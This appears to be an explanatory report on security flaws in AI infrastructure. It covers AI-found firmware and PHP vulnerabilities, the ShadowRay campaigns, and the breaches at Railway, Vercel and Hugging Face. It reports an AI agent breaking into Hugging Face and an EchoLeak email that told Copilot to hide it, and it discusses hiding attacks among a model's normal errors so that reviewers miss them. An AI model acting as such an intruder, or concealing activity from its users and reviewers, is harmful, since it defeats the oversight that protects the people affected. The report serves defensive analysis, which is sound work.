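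The results from RAND and from Herr and colleagues differ in large part because they sampled different kinds of flaws. RAND studied exploits held by a group that made its living from flaws other people had not found. Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to vendors, in products that many researchers search with similar tools. A flaw that is easy to find is more likely to be reported several times and less likely to remain in a professional's secret collection.

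The studies also counted different events. RAND counted a rediscovery only when the flaw became public, while Herr and colleagues could include a second private report to the vendor. However, they could count duplicates only until the vendor published a fix, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. If the fix came quickly, the counting period might be only a few weeks. They describe their rates as annualised, but the true chance of rediscovery over a full year could be higher.

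Simply scaling the rates up would be wrong, however, because in Chrome and Android more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, and the rate then levelled off. This suggests a mixture of easy flaws that several people find at about the same time and hard ones that may stay secret for years. Shared tools add to the clustering. In some cases, one of the two reports came from Google's automated testing system for Chrome. The researchers also had to correct their data after mistakenly counting as rediscoveries some flaws that the system had reported twice by itself.

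The two estimates are closer than they look, because RAND's survival data fit a yearly rate of 13.5% better than one of 5.7%. If 12.7% were a yearly rate, an attacker would have exclusive use of a flaw for 7.4 years on average, compared with 6.9 in RAND's data. The agreement is partly luck, because the samples and counting methods differ so much, but both periods are longer than the 3.3 years in the simple race.

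Neither study measures how often an attacker and a defender find the same flaw, the overlap that matters most for Rescorla's argument. Herr and colleagues do note that, of five serious vulnerabilities in a leaked collection of US National Security Agency tools, one had already become known through someone else's attacks. That is 20%, but with only five cases the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 70%.

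### An 18-year-old flaw found twice in four months

In 2026, two companies' AI models independently found the same flaw in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build firmware. Firmware is the software that runs first when a computer starts. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is in the part of EDK II that lets a machine load its operating system over a network. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), an attacker can send a booting machine oversized error messages that overflow a fixed area of memory. The attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine during the short time it is booting. The attack reliably crashes the machine, and an attacker who knows the exact firmware version can also run code on it.

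Both companies traced the faulty calculation to April 2008. Earlier reports called the flaw 16 years old because they counted from November 2010, when programmers carried the same mistake into code for a newer network protocol. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers had since revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had targeted it.

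The security company Quarkslab had found nine other vulnerabilities in the same networking package and disclosed them in January 2024. Quarkslab called its work a "cursory inspection", according to SecurityWeek. The package has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 the EDK II project ranked it the most urgent of its unmaintained packages.

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026. Its system uses Gemini models to identify possible flaws, then cross-checks them, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach them. An engineer then reviews the results. The engineers then built a working attack that made a machine start an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, the feature meant to prevent this, was still on.

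In early September, an unreleased Anthropic research model found an 18-year-old flaw in server firmware. It had only the code, with no crash reports or testing tools to suggest where to look. The model also wrote a fix, tests for the fix, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked all of these before sending the fix to the maintainers. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines.

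The flaw went 18 years without a known discovery, then was found twice about four months apart. If everyone searching the code had together found it at a constant average rate of once in 18 years, the chance of a second discovery within four months would be under 2%. It is more likely that the rate rose suddenly, and better AI tools are the obvious explanation. The nine vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 may also have drawn attention to the package. But one case can't show how often AI models find the same flaws, especially since this one made news partly because of the coincidence.

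The case also shows how much less time attackers could have to use a flaw in secret. If the finder in May had been an attacker, defenders would have learned of the flaw four months later, when Anthropic found it in September. That is much shorter than the years in RAND's data, though an attacker who had found the flaw in 2010 would have had about 16 years to use it.

AI systems run their models on servers, and most server makers and data centres use the affected firmware, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) adds that data centres routinely start machines over a network to install or restore them, and that many servers try this first when they power on. An attacker who controls a server before its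 operating system loads could interfere with everything the server handles later, including a model's weights and its users' conversations. Retraining the model or filtering its prompts would not prevent this.

The flaw is much harder to exploit than an Ollama server left open to the internet, because an attacker has to reach the machine while it boots. That would probably require access to the data centre's internal network first. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported on 2 December that no attacks using the flaw were known, although three public code collections already contained attack code.

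### Whether AI search favours defenders

AI tools have found many other old flaws. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, almost all without human guidance. Many were ten or twenty years old. The oldest, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone unnoticed through 16 years of testing and review.

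The optimistic conclusion that defenders are catching up depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

AI can find flaws that earlier methods missed. The maintainers of OpenBSD and EDK II have repaired such flaws, so the evidence doesn't depend on a company's description of its own model. The advantage over older methods is harder to measure. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, found a clear jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A defender can often repair a flaw without an exploit, while an attacker usually needs one, so attackers gain more if AI makes exploits much easier to write but flaws only slightly easier to find.

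Defenders may also have better tools, at least for a time. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and the model that found the EDK II flaw was still unreleased in November. In the simple race, this raises *d* but not *a*. Such a lead can be short, however. Google had found the EDK II flaw about four months before Anthropic did, using a different company's models and a different method, so the ability was already not limited to one laboratory. When attackers get comparable tools, *a* rises too, and the odds move back towards their original level.

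The temporary lead can still do lasting good if defenders use it to remove flaws that attackers would otherwise find later. Old code is a good place to start, because a single search can find mistakes programmers made over decades. But defenders also have to fix what they find, and when Anthropic announced the Mythos findings, fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities had a complete fix, according to a summary by Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026).

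Cost should favour defenders in some cases. A thousand runs of Mythos on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw, according to Anthropic, as quoted by PC Gamer. A large company can easily afford that, and it can search all its code before release and act on the results. The same search is expensive for volunteers who maintain a small package, and a package without a maintainer has nobody to order one. A criminal group or a government could also afford $20,000, and it can choose the most neglected code that still gives access to valuable machines. In the EDK II case, two large companies voluntarily searched code that had no designated maintainer.

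The most uncertain claim is that there are few enough flaws for defenders to find them all. In Anderson's example with a million rare flaws, the two sides keep finding different ones, so the defenders' repairs hardly affect the attackers. Rescorla's 2004 study of bug databases found that finding vulnerabilities reduced the number remaining very slowly, if at all. At that time, most defenders could not have done a million hours of skilled searching. Automated search makes that much searching more realistic for both defenders and attackers.

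The overlap between independent searches can help to estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they mark a catch, release it and see what share of the next catch has marks. Suppose that two AI tools each find 100 flaws in a program and that 20 of these are the same. Each tool has then found about a fifth of what the other found, which suggests that each finds about a fifth of all the flaws. The estimated total is:

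100 × 100/20 = 500

Together, the two tools have found 180 different flaws, so about 320 remain. If both tools had found 80 of the same flaws, the estimated total would be only 125, and defenders would have found nearly all of them.

This estimate is too low if both tools are good at finding the same kinds of flaw, because it then undercounts the kinds that both miss. Models trained on similar code may well miss the same kinds. Even so, companies that search the same software could publish how much their findings overlap, which would be much better evidence than a single striking coincidence. The overlap between two defenders' models also gives a rough idea of how often an attacker with a similar model would find the same flaws, the rate on which Rescorla's argument depends.

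Programmers also keep adding flaws. Anderson's 2005 paper suggests that new code can cancel out the gains from repairing old code, so a program that changes quickly may never become much safer. This is a particular problem for AI software, which is young and grows fast. Searching each change for flaws before release would help, and defenders have an advantage at this stage because attackers usually can't see a company's unreleased code. But for open-source projects that develop in public, attackers can search each change as soon as it appears.

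Defenders can also reduce the number of flaws they must race attackers to find by shrinking the attack surface, the part of a program that an outsider can reach. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this "the one thing that reliably works". *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, October 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open-source projects. Anthropic thinks hunting for individual vulnerabilities is not enough, according to *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026). One of the issues Claude flagged had gone unnoticed for 21 years.

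In the simple race, turning off features that contain 15 of a system's 20 flaws lowers the chance that attackers win at least one from 99.7% to 76%, a bigger drop than from tripling the search rate. But tripling the search rate shortens the total time that attackers have a secret flaw to use by more than turning off those features does. Turning off a feature also protects against flaws that neither side has found, including any that an attacker's next model could find and the defender's could not. For the EDK II flaw, an operator who doesn't need network booting can turn it off without waiting for new firmware.

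## Why an attack can go unnoticed

A defender can know about a flaw without knowing that someone is using it, or notice an attack without knowing which flaw let the attacker in.

The second situation arose in October 2026 at Railway, a company that hosts other developers' software. An intruder got in through a vulnerability that Railway did not know it had. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an alert about unusual requests reached the engineer on call about six and a half hours later. Railway then knew about the attack, but it did not know about the vulnerability until the engineer traced the requests to a stolen credential and that credential back to the vulnerability.

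The lack of authentication in Ray, a job scheduler that divides AI work among many machines, was public knowledge by November 2023. Attackers were already exploiting it, but nobody reported the attacks until March 2024. Security specialists call the time an intruder goes undetected the dwell time, and in Ray's case it kept growing after the flaw was public.

Some defenders of a system may also know things about it that others don't. Ray's developers had always known that it did not check who sent a job, but many of the people who ran it were unaware of this.

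### ShadowRay

The company Anyscale maintains Ray. Operators control a cluster, or group of connected machines, through a web page called the dashboard. Anyone who could reach the dashboard could submit any program as a job.

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them but not the fifth, the missing authentication, which received the identifier CVE-2023-48022 on 28 November.

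Two days later, Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explained why the company did not consider this a vulnerability, "or even a bug". Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so Anyscale placed the security boundary outside the cluster and told operators to keep untrusted machines from reaching the cluster. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on it too much and neglect to secure their networks. It accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

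This reasoning is consistent, but it depends on operators knowing they have to supply the protection themselves. Oligo Security, which investigated the attacks, found that Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a popular cluster manager, encouraged settings that made the dashboard accept connections from any network. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the CVE or the interface for submitting jobs.

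The CVE record is labeled "disputed" because Anyscale objected. The label means the CVE Program takes no side. Many scanners skip disputed records, and the OSV database did not list this one at the time, even though its severity score was 9.8 out of 10. A security team could therefore scan an open cluster and get a clean result.

The earliest trace of an attack that Oligo found dates from 5 September 2023, when someone used a Ray job to open a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. The CVE record appeared 12 weeks later. Oligo made the attacks public 17 weeks after that, on 26 March 2024, the date given in R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*.

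Most of the compromised clusters that Oligo identified were running cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells. Job histories also showed that attackers had copied password hashes, the scrambled form in which a machine stores passwords. On the same machines, Oligo found keys to production databases, cloud accounts, Slack, the payment company Stripe, OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. With a Hugging Face key, an attacker could replace a company's published model with an altered one. The keys show what the attackers could reach, but there is little evidence of what they took. Oligo's estimate of almost a billion dollars is for the value of the affected computing power, not the attackers' earnings.

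The number of victims is uncertain too. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers, and elsewhere hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. Two days after the report, Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted only 315 exposed hosts worldwide. Some operators may have closed their dashboards by then, and one exposed host can give access to a whole cluster. If the scan was reasonably complete, though, there were probably hundreds of separate victims.

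Anyscale responded with a tool that checked whether outsiders could reach a cluster. The company described the affected clusters as "misconfigured" and warned that a cluster that passed the check could still be reachable, because a firewall might forward traffic from a port the tool had not tested. The tool also could not detect whether someone had already broken in.

### The second campaign

In early November 2025, Oligo found a different group attacking Ray clusters through the same missing authentication. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that the campaign may have started in September 2024. More than 230,000 Ray servers were now reachable from the internet, up from the few thousand Oligo had observed before. Some were honeypots, decoys researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the rest as vulnerable or compromised.

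One server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets from several years of a company's work. Another victim's cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers mined cryptocurrency, stole database passwords, flooded other websites with traffic and used each captured cluster to search for others to attack. When GitHub closed the account they used to distribute their software, they opened another within two hours.

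Anyscale announced built-in authentication on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo's report and almost two years after promising it. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, acknowledged that relying on the network alone was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". At first, operators had to turn authentication on. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 makes it the default for local clusters and version 2.61 for all clusters. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still has the "disputed" label.

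### Practising out of sight

An attacker who practises on a private copy, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, leaves no failed attempts on the real target.

One stage of the Railway attack was easier to detect than the other. The intruder first tried the stolen credential on several internal systems without success, and unusual requests made with it eventually set off the alert. But the credential also gave access to a copy of Railway's internal code. The intruder could use AI agents to search that copy for further weaknesses without sending Railway any more requests.

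Railway replaced the credential, fixed the original flaw and reopened its service without knowing that the intruder had the code. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the code revealed a badly configured authentication mechanism. The intruder used it to reach customers' encrypted secrets and the information needed to decrypt them.

Studying a system's code also lets attackers do their trial and error away from the target, though it is not a full rehearsal. Attackers have long bought or stolen software to practise on. AI lets them study the copy faster, and when developers publish a model's weights, attackers can get an exact copy of the part that makes the decisions.

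### Attacks that look like normal work

Cryptocurrency mining uses a lot of computing power, so an operator might notice a sudden jump in usage. The 2025 Ray attackers often limited their miners to about 60% of a cluster's processors. They gave the miners names like those of ordinary system services and sent the mining traffic through the port that secure websites use. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% use of the graphics processors while a hidden program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of their memory.

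These techniques are old, and the attackers did not apply them consistently. Some clusters ran at 99% or 100% of capacity, which even basic monitoring could have detected. But attacks are unusually easy to hide among AI work, because a legitimate training job can also keep expensive machines busy for days.

A newer possibility is hiding an attack among a model's ordinary errors. If an accounting program adds two numbers incorrectly, somebody will probably investigate, but people expect a language model to make mistakes. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are normally wrong and an attacker corrupts another 0.1%. A reviewer who checks 10,000 random answers would normally find about 200 errors. The attack would add about 10, but the count would often vary by about 14 through chance alone, so the increase would be hard to notice.

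To make the attack stand out by three standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance, the reviewer would have to check *N* answers, where:

0.001*N* = 3√(0.02 × 0.98 × *N*), so *N* ≈ 176,000

Even this assumes that the reviewer knows the normal error rate exactly. Checking is easier if the attacker corrupts answers on only one subject and the reviewer knows which.

There is little public evidence of this kind of concealment. On one compromised Ray cluster, Oligo saw a model handling a user's query in real time and noted that an attacker could have changed the request or the response, but did not report that anyone had. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, but that was a demonstration by researchers.

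### Logs that nobody reads

Ray keeps a history of the jobs it has run. On the compromised clusters, this history included the commands the attackers used to steal passwords and open reverse shells, and anyone who opened the dashboard could have seen them.

Lumelsky and Elbaz found that when one of the 2025 group's programs failed, the attackers read the error message in the job history to see why, then changed the program until it worked.

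Logs go unread in every kind of computing, but attacks by AI agents can produce far more to read. In July 2026, an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and spent about two and a half days inside its systems. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, from skybrian-links, quotes Hugging Face's account of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, a longer period than the agent spent inside. That is roughly 160 actions an hour, and it counts only those "that we were able to recover". Investigators recovered them from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. An attacker who kept no such logs, or deleted them, would have been harder to follow.

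### Gaps between organisations

Everyone involved with Ray could reasonably expect someone else to notice an attack. Anyscale left network protection to operators, some operators trusted settings from the official guide, and security teams relied on scanners that ignored the disputed record.

Attackers can also go unnoticed when they steal the keys that let companies use AI models. A key works like a password, and anyone who uses it runs up charges on its owner's account. The model's maker can see heavy use but may not know that the key is stolen. The key's owner knows what normal use looks like but may not check until the bill arrives. A hosting company that stores the key may see neither the use nor the bill.

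Breaches at two hosting companies exposed customers' AI service keys within a few months of each other in 2026. OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026) describes unauthorised use and financial losses after the Zeabur breach in Taiwan in August. At Railway, the other company, thieves ran up about $740,000 in charges. Railway estimates that the intruder decrypted secrets from at most 100,000 customer workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. In Railway's first public notice, *Security Disclosure*, Cooper (2026) said the company had asked AI providers to revoke all the keys as a precaution, which did not require knowing which ones the thieves were using.

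Thieves have run computing at cloud customers' expense for years. A stolen AI key can also be used for distillation, in which a buyer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Cooper and colleagues believe that Railway's attacker intended to sell keys for this purpose. The model's maker might have trouble detecting such a buyer, whose questions could look much like an ordinary customer's.

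### Tools the operator does not know about

Operators are unlikely to monitor software they do not know they have. According to the security company Field Effect, Ray can be hard to find because it often arrives as a Python package inside an AI project, not as an application the IT department installs. An organisation may have copies on developers' computers, in the cloud and inside packaged software.

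In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had from 17 to 20 August to update Ray or stop using it. An agency without a list of its Ray installations would have needed part of that time to find them.

Employees can also connect outside AI tools to their work accounts. SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users' data* (2026) reports that Vercel, a web development company, lost customer data in April 2026 through a breach that began with Context.ai, an outside service that uses AI to automate office tasks. Breached.company adds that Context.ai had stopped an intrusion into its systems around March but had not promptly cancelled all the tokens that gave it access to users' accounts. In April, the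 attacker used one of these tokens to impersonate a Vercel employee on Google's office software. The token would have looked to Google like permission the employee had given.

IT departments have complained about unapproved software for decades. AI assistants make the consequences worse because they are most useful when they can read a person's mail, files and calendar.

### How attacks came to light

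The dwell times in four well-documented cases range from hours to more than a year.

| Attack | How it came to light | Approximate dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| Ray, first campaign | Outside researchers examined open clusters | Up to 7 months |
| Ray, second campaign | Outside researchers examined open clusters | Up to 14 months |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The company detected it, largely with its own AI | Up to 2.5 days |
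| Railway, October 2026 | An automated alert reached an engineer | 6.5 hours |

Both Ray campaigns were discovered because a security company happened to look. Oligo returned to Ray in 2025 after noticing it on customers' systems. Oligo sells monitoring software, so it benefits from publicising such attacks, but the job histories are strong evidence that the attacks happened.

Hugging Face and Railway noticed their intruders themselves. Both are technology companies with staff who can respond at any hour, so they were probably faster than average. Their attackers were also conspicuous. The agent that attacked Hugging Face took thousands of small actions, and Railway's intruder tried many routes at once. An attacker who made a few careful requests a day would have been much harder for them to notice.

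Detecting an attack doesn't necessarily stop it. Railway's first alert came at 13:58 UTC on 20 October, and by that evening the company believed it had contained the intruder. It did not finally remove the intruder until 09:24 the next day. Cooper's public notice of 21 October mentions unusual activity detected "earlier this morning". This probably refers to the later stage, when the intruder reached customers' secrets. Anyone relying on that notice would date the detection most of a day too late.

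An intruder broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that exploited the company's data-processing software. When investigators submitted material from the attack to commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked it, according to the security company Elastic. Hugging Face therefore used its own model to reconstruct what had happened. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had tampered with its public models or datasets.

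Evidence can also come from a third party. The Stack reports that Hudson Rock, a company that tracks password-stealing software, linked the Vercel breach to a Context.ai employee's computer infected in February 2026. The computer's browser history showed downloads of cheats for the game Roblox, a common source of such infections. Hudson Rock thought this was the origin partly because it had no record of any other Context.ai infection in that period. That is reasonable, but Hudson Rock could have missed other infections.

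### Attacks missing from every record

The best-hidden attacks never become incident reports. How much reassurance a defender can take from a lack of reports depends on how likely an attack is to produce one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone has exploited a particular flaw, and that a fraction *r* of exploited flaws lead to a report. If no report appears, the remaining chance of exploitation is:

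0.5(1 − *r*)/(1 − 0.5*r*)

If a flaw had a 50% chance of having been exploited, and 90% of exploited flaws led to a public report, the absence of a report would reduce that chance to 9%. If only 10% led to a report, it would reduce the chance to 47%. In February 2024 there were still no public reports of attacks on Ray, but this was weak evidence that none had happened, because few victims seem to have been checking their job histories.

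Microsoft's statement that it had no evidence that EchoLeak was used against customers may be more informative. Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so once the company knew how the attack worked, it could have searched its records for the same pattern. The value of such a search depends on which records Microsoft kept and how far back they went.

Known attacks are also an unrepresentative sample. A cryptocurrency miner has to keep running to make money, and many miners join public pools that rank their members. Oligo found one of the Ray attackers ranked 148th out of 3,216 in such a pool. A thief who copied a model would have had no reason to stay connected. Incident reports therefore probably overstate how common mining is relative to theft. Average dwell times are similarly biased because they leave out intruders nobody has caught yet.

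Even the recorded end date of a known campaign may only show when someone stopped looking. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the last sighting of the first Ray campaign to March 2024. Its source is Oligo's report, which came out that month and could not have covered later activity.

A company can estimate how many attacks it misses by staging harmless ones without warning its security staff. If the staff notice 5 out of 20, their detection rate is about 25%, although with so few trials it could be from 9% to 49%. Detecting three real attacks in a year would then suggest about 12 in total. The true number is higher if real attackers hide better than the company's testers.

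## What happens between discovery and repair

After a flaw is discovered, a system remains exposed until someone writes and tests a fix, the developer releases it, and the system's operator installs it. The time between release and installation is called the patch gap, and during it attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. With an open-source program, anyone can compare the new version with the old one, see which lines changed, and work out what input the old lines mishandled. Attackers can do the same with closed software, though it takes more skill. They may then need only a day to find a flaw that had stayed hidden for ten years.

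Some attackers start exploiting a flaw only after a fix is released. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before Microsoft fixed it in July 2025, and three more did so afterward.

### Minus seven days

Time-to-exploit is the time from the release of a fix to the first known attack. It is negative if the attack comes first. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimated a mean of −7 days for 2025 (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*). The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024.

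Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from Mandiant, takes the figure to mean that vulnerabilities are "often exploited a week before a patch even exists". A mean can't show that. Suppose that attackers first use nine flaws five days after the fix, and a tenth flaw 115 days before it. The mean is:

(9 × 5 − 115)/10 = −7 days

Nine of the ten attacks came after the fix. But one zero-day exploited quietly for months can matter more than many ordinary cases, and the three flaws Mandiant's investigators encountered most often in 2025 were all zero-days.

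The mean also leaves out flaws that nobody has attacked, which have no time-to-exploit and make up nearly all flaws. Rapid7, which sells security software, reports in its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* that attackers exploited 0.8% of disclosed vulnerabilities in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. For exploited flaws, Rapid7 gives a median of 5 days until CISA listed the flaw in its catalogue, but a few slow cases pulled the mean up to 28.5 days.

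Figures for recent years may also be too low, because the data can't yet include a flaw that a vendor fixed in 2025 and attackers first use in 2027. Still, Mandiant's estimate is useful to anyone who runs the kind of internet-facing business software its clients use. Patching quickly would not have stopped the first attacks on the flaws its investigators encountered most often.

The evidence for AI software consists of individual cases. In March 2026, the security company Sysdig recorded attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, about 20 hours after a security advisory was published. An operator who installed updates once a week would probably have been too late. The earliest known attack on Ray's missing authentication came 12 weeks before the CVE record, so no patching schedule would have helped. Both cases drew attention because they were serious, and they are weak evidence about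 the thousands of AI-related CVE records that attackers have ignored.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The best-documented recent race to repair flaws before attackers could use them involved PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers used AI to find out how dangerous PHP's flaws were, though PHP itself isn't AI software.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains two flaws that people soon called PHP2Shell. In the first, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-finished internal data that PHP would later treat as valid. In the second, a badly timed error could leave PHP pointing to memory that had belonged to an earlier request. Under the right conditions, an attacker without a password could use either flaw to run code on the server.

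Signs of the memory problem first appeared in 2024, while a PHP developer was fixing a different problem that the security company Quarkslab had found in an audit. The security team suspected it might be exploitable but couldn't see how. The team prepared several fixes, each with a drawback: one might break existing programs, another might give attackers a new way to crash servers, and another would have required changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation later called the delay "a structural failure".

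On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began another audit as part of an OpenAI programme. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported that the memory problem let an attacker run code, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Over the next six weeks, OpenAI and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it. Defenders had therefore known about the flaw for about two years before they knew it was a serious vulnerability. Its discovery lag depends on which of those dates an analyst uses, and Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, used the earlier one.

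From 11 August, the fix was the PHP Foundation's top priority. The plan was to get it to the biggest web hosts before the public release, so that attackers who studied it would find fewer unprotected servers. The events of October then followed quickly:

- **17 October.** Amazon detected an attempted attack, according to Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.
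- **20 October.** The two CVE numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC, two days before the planned release. At 21:57, a decoy server received a request that looked like an attack, as OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) records.
- **21 October.** The PHP project released the fixes. Officials in several countries told companies to install them or consider taking their sites down. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that 4chan and some Wikipedia services went offline to patch.
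- **22 October.** Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that mass activity had begun shortly after the release.
- **26 October.** CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 29 October to patch.
- **28 October.** An attacker took over one of the security company GreyNoise's deliberately vulnerable servers, the first success it had seen.

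The 17 October attack came three days before the leak. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Nobody has publicly established which.

These dates also show how much time-to-exploit depends on what counts as an attack. It is −4 days if Amazon's attempt counts, 5 days by CISA's catalogue, and 7 days if only a successful attack on GreyNoise's servers counts.

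### What followed, and what didn't

The feared mass hacking of websites did not happen. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts by the evening of 28 October, of which two succeeded, both from the same address. A day later the company had counted at least six successes, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). These figures come from decoys, so they do not measure the success rate against real websites, but they suggest that most attackers did not have a working exploit. Adrian Sanabria, who was following the attacks, thought none of the public attack code worked. The security companies Calif and Trail of Bits apparently had working code but kept it private.

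Sabin wrote that hackers could "easily exploit" the flaws, but Wiz, quoted in the same article, seems to have been right that an attack needed "an exceptionally complex chain of steps".

A few attackers managed to exploit the flaws. The security company Dream described a campaign against Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose software includes PHP, and attributed it to a Chinese group. The attackers adapted the exploit to that product, used it to run commands on a firewall, then gained full control through a separate Linux flaw. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, reported that the AI-enabled campaign hit two dozen targets, some linked to the US government. On the same day, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported that nobody had used the flaws to compromise a site running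 WordPress, the website software.

By December, people in the industry were asking whether they had overreacted, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) examines that question. The small number of victims doesn't settle it, because either fast patching or the difficulty of exploiting the flaw could explain why there were so few. But more than 22.6 million exposed installations were still potentially affected at the end of October. If patching had been the main protection, attackers should have been taking over the unpatched ones in large numbers. The difficulty of the exploit therefore probably protected installations at least as much as patching did in those first days. That protection can disappear as soon as someone publishes working attack code, so the rush to patch was still sensible.

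The fixes of 21 October did not finish the repair. Two days later, a related flaw in the feature that tracks file upload progress became public. PHP did not announce updates for it until mid-November, almost four weeks after the disclosure, as *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported. Another flaw followed on 23 November, described in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). A prominent fix draws researchers and attackers to the surrounding code, where similar mistakes are likely.

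### A fix that had to pass through many hands

The 18-year-old flaw that two companies' AI models both found in EDK II, a body of firmware code, took longer to repair. The project's maintainers merged the source fix on 15 October 2026 and published an advisory on 22 October, rating the flaw 9.5 out of 10. On 1 December, The Hacker News reported that the firmware containing the fix was still reaching servers "model by model".

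A website operator can usually install a PHP update directly, but the EDK II fix is a change to shared source code. Each hardware maker has to add it to its own firmware, test the result on each model and release an update. A data centre then has to install that update and restart its servers, and has to be careful because faulty firmware can stop a machine from starting.

The EDK II code is public, so a knowledgeable reader could have studied the fix a week before the advisory. By early December, attack code was also available, while many owners were still waiting for an update. They could turn off network booting in the meantime, but a data centre that uses it to set up machines would have to set them up another way. CERT/CC's model of event orders treats deployment as a single event, but here it happened separately for each kind of server.

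### Too many repairs at once

Organisations usually have more than one flaw to repair, and AI tools are adding to the queue. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 CVE records and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helped to group and check the reports, but a person made every decision and worked on every fix.

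Operators also have to choose what to patch first. Czarniak suggests a score that combines the severity of the flaw, the importance of the affected machine and the activity of attackers, each from 0 to 100. With sample weights, the formula is:

score = 0.2 × severity + 0.4 × machine + 0.4 × threat

The flaw in Meta's Llama Stack is a good test of this method because it had two official severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Suppose it is on an internet-facing server with customers' data, which counts as 100, and attack code exists, which counts as 75. Its total is about 83 with the lower severity score and 89 with the higher one, so it is urgent either way. A flaw with a severity of 9.8 on an internal machine with no sensitive data scores only about 40 if attacks on it are theoretical. The weights are judgement calls, but an operator who uses this method won't spend the first day on a flaw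 that no outsider can reach.

Czarniak gives a threat score of 75 to kinds of flaw that AI agents can easily exploit, whether or not anyone has published an attack. That seems right if agents can write an exploit from an advisory within hours.

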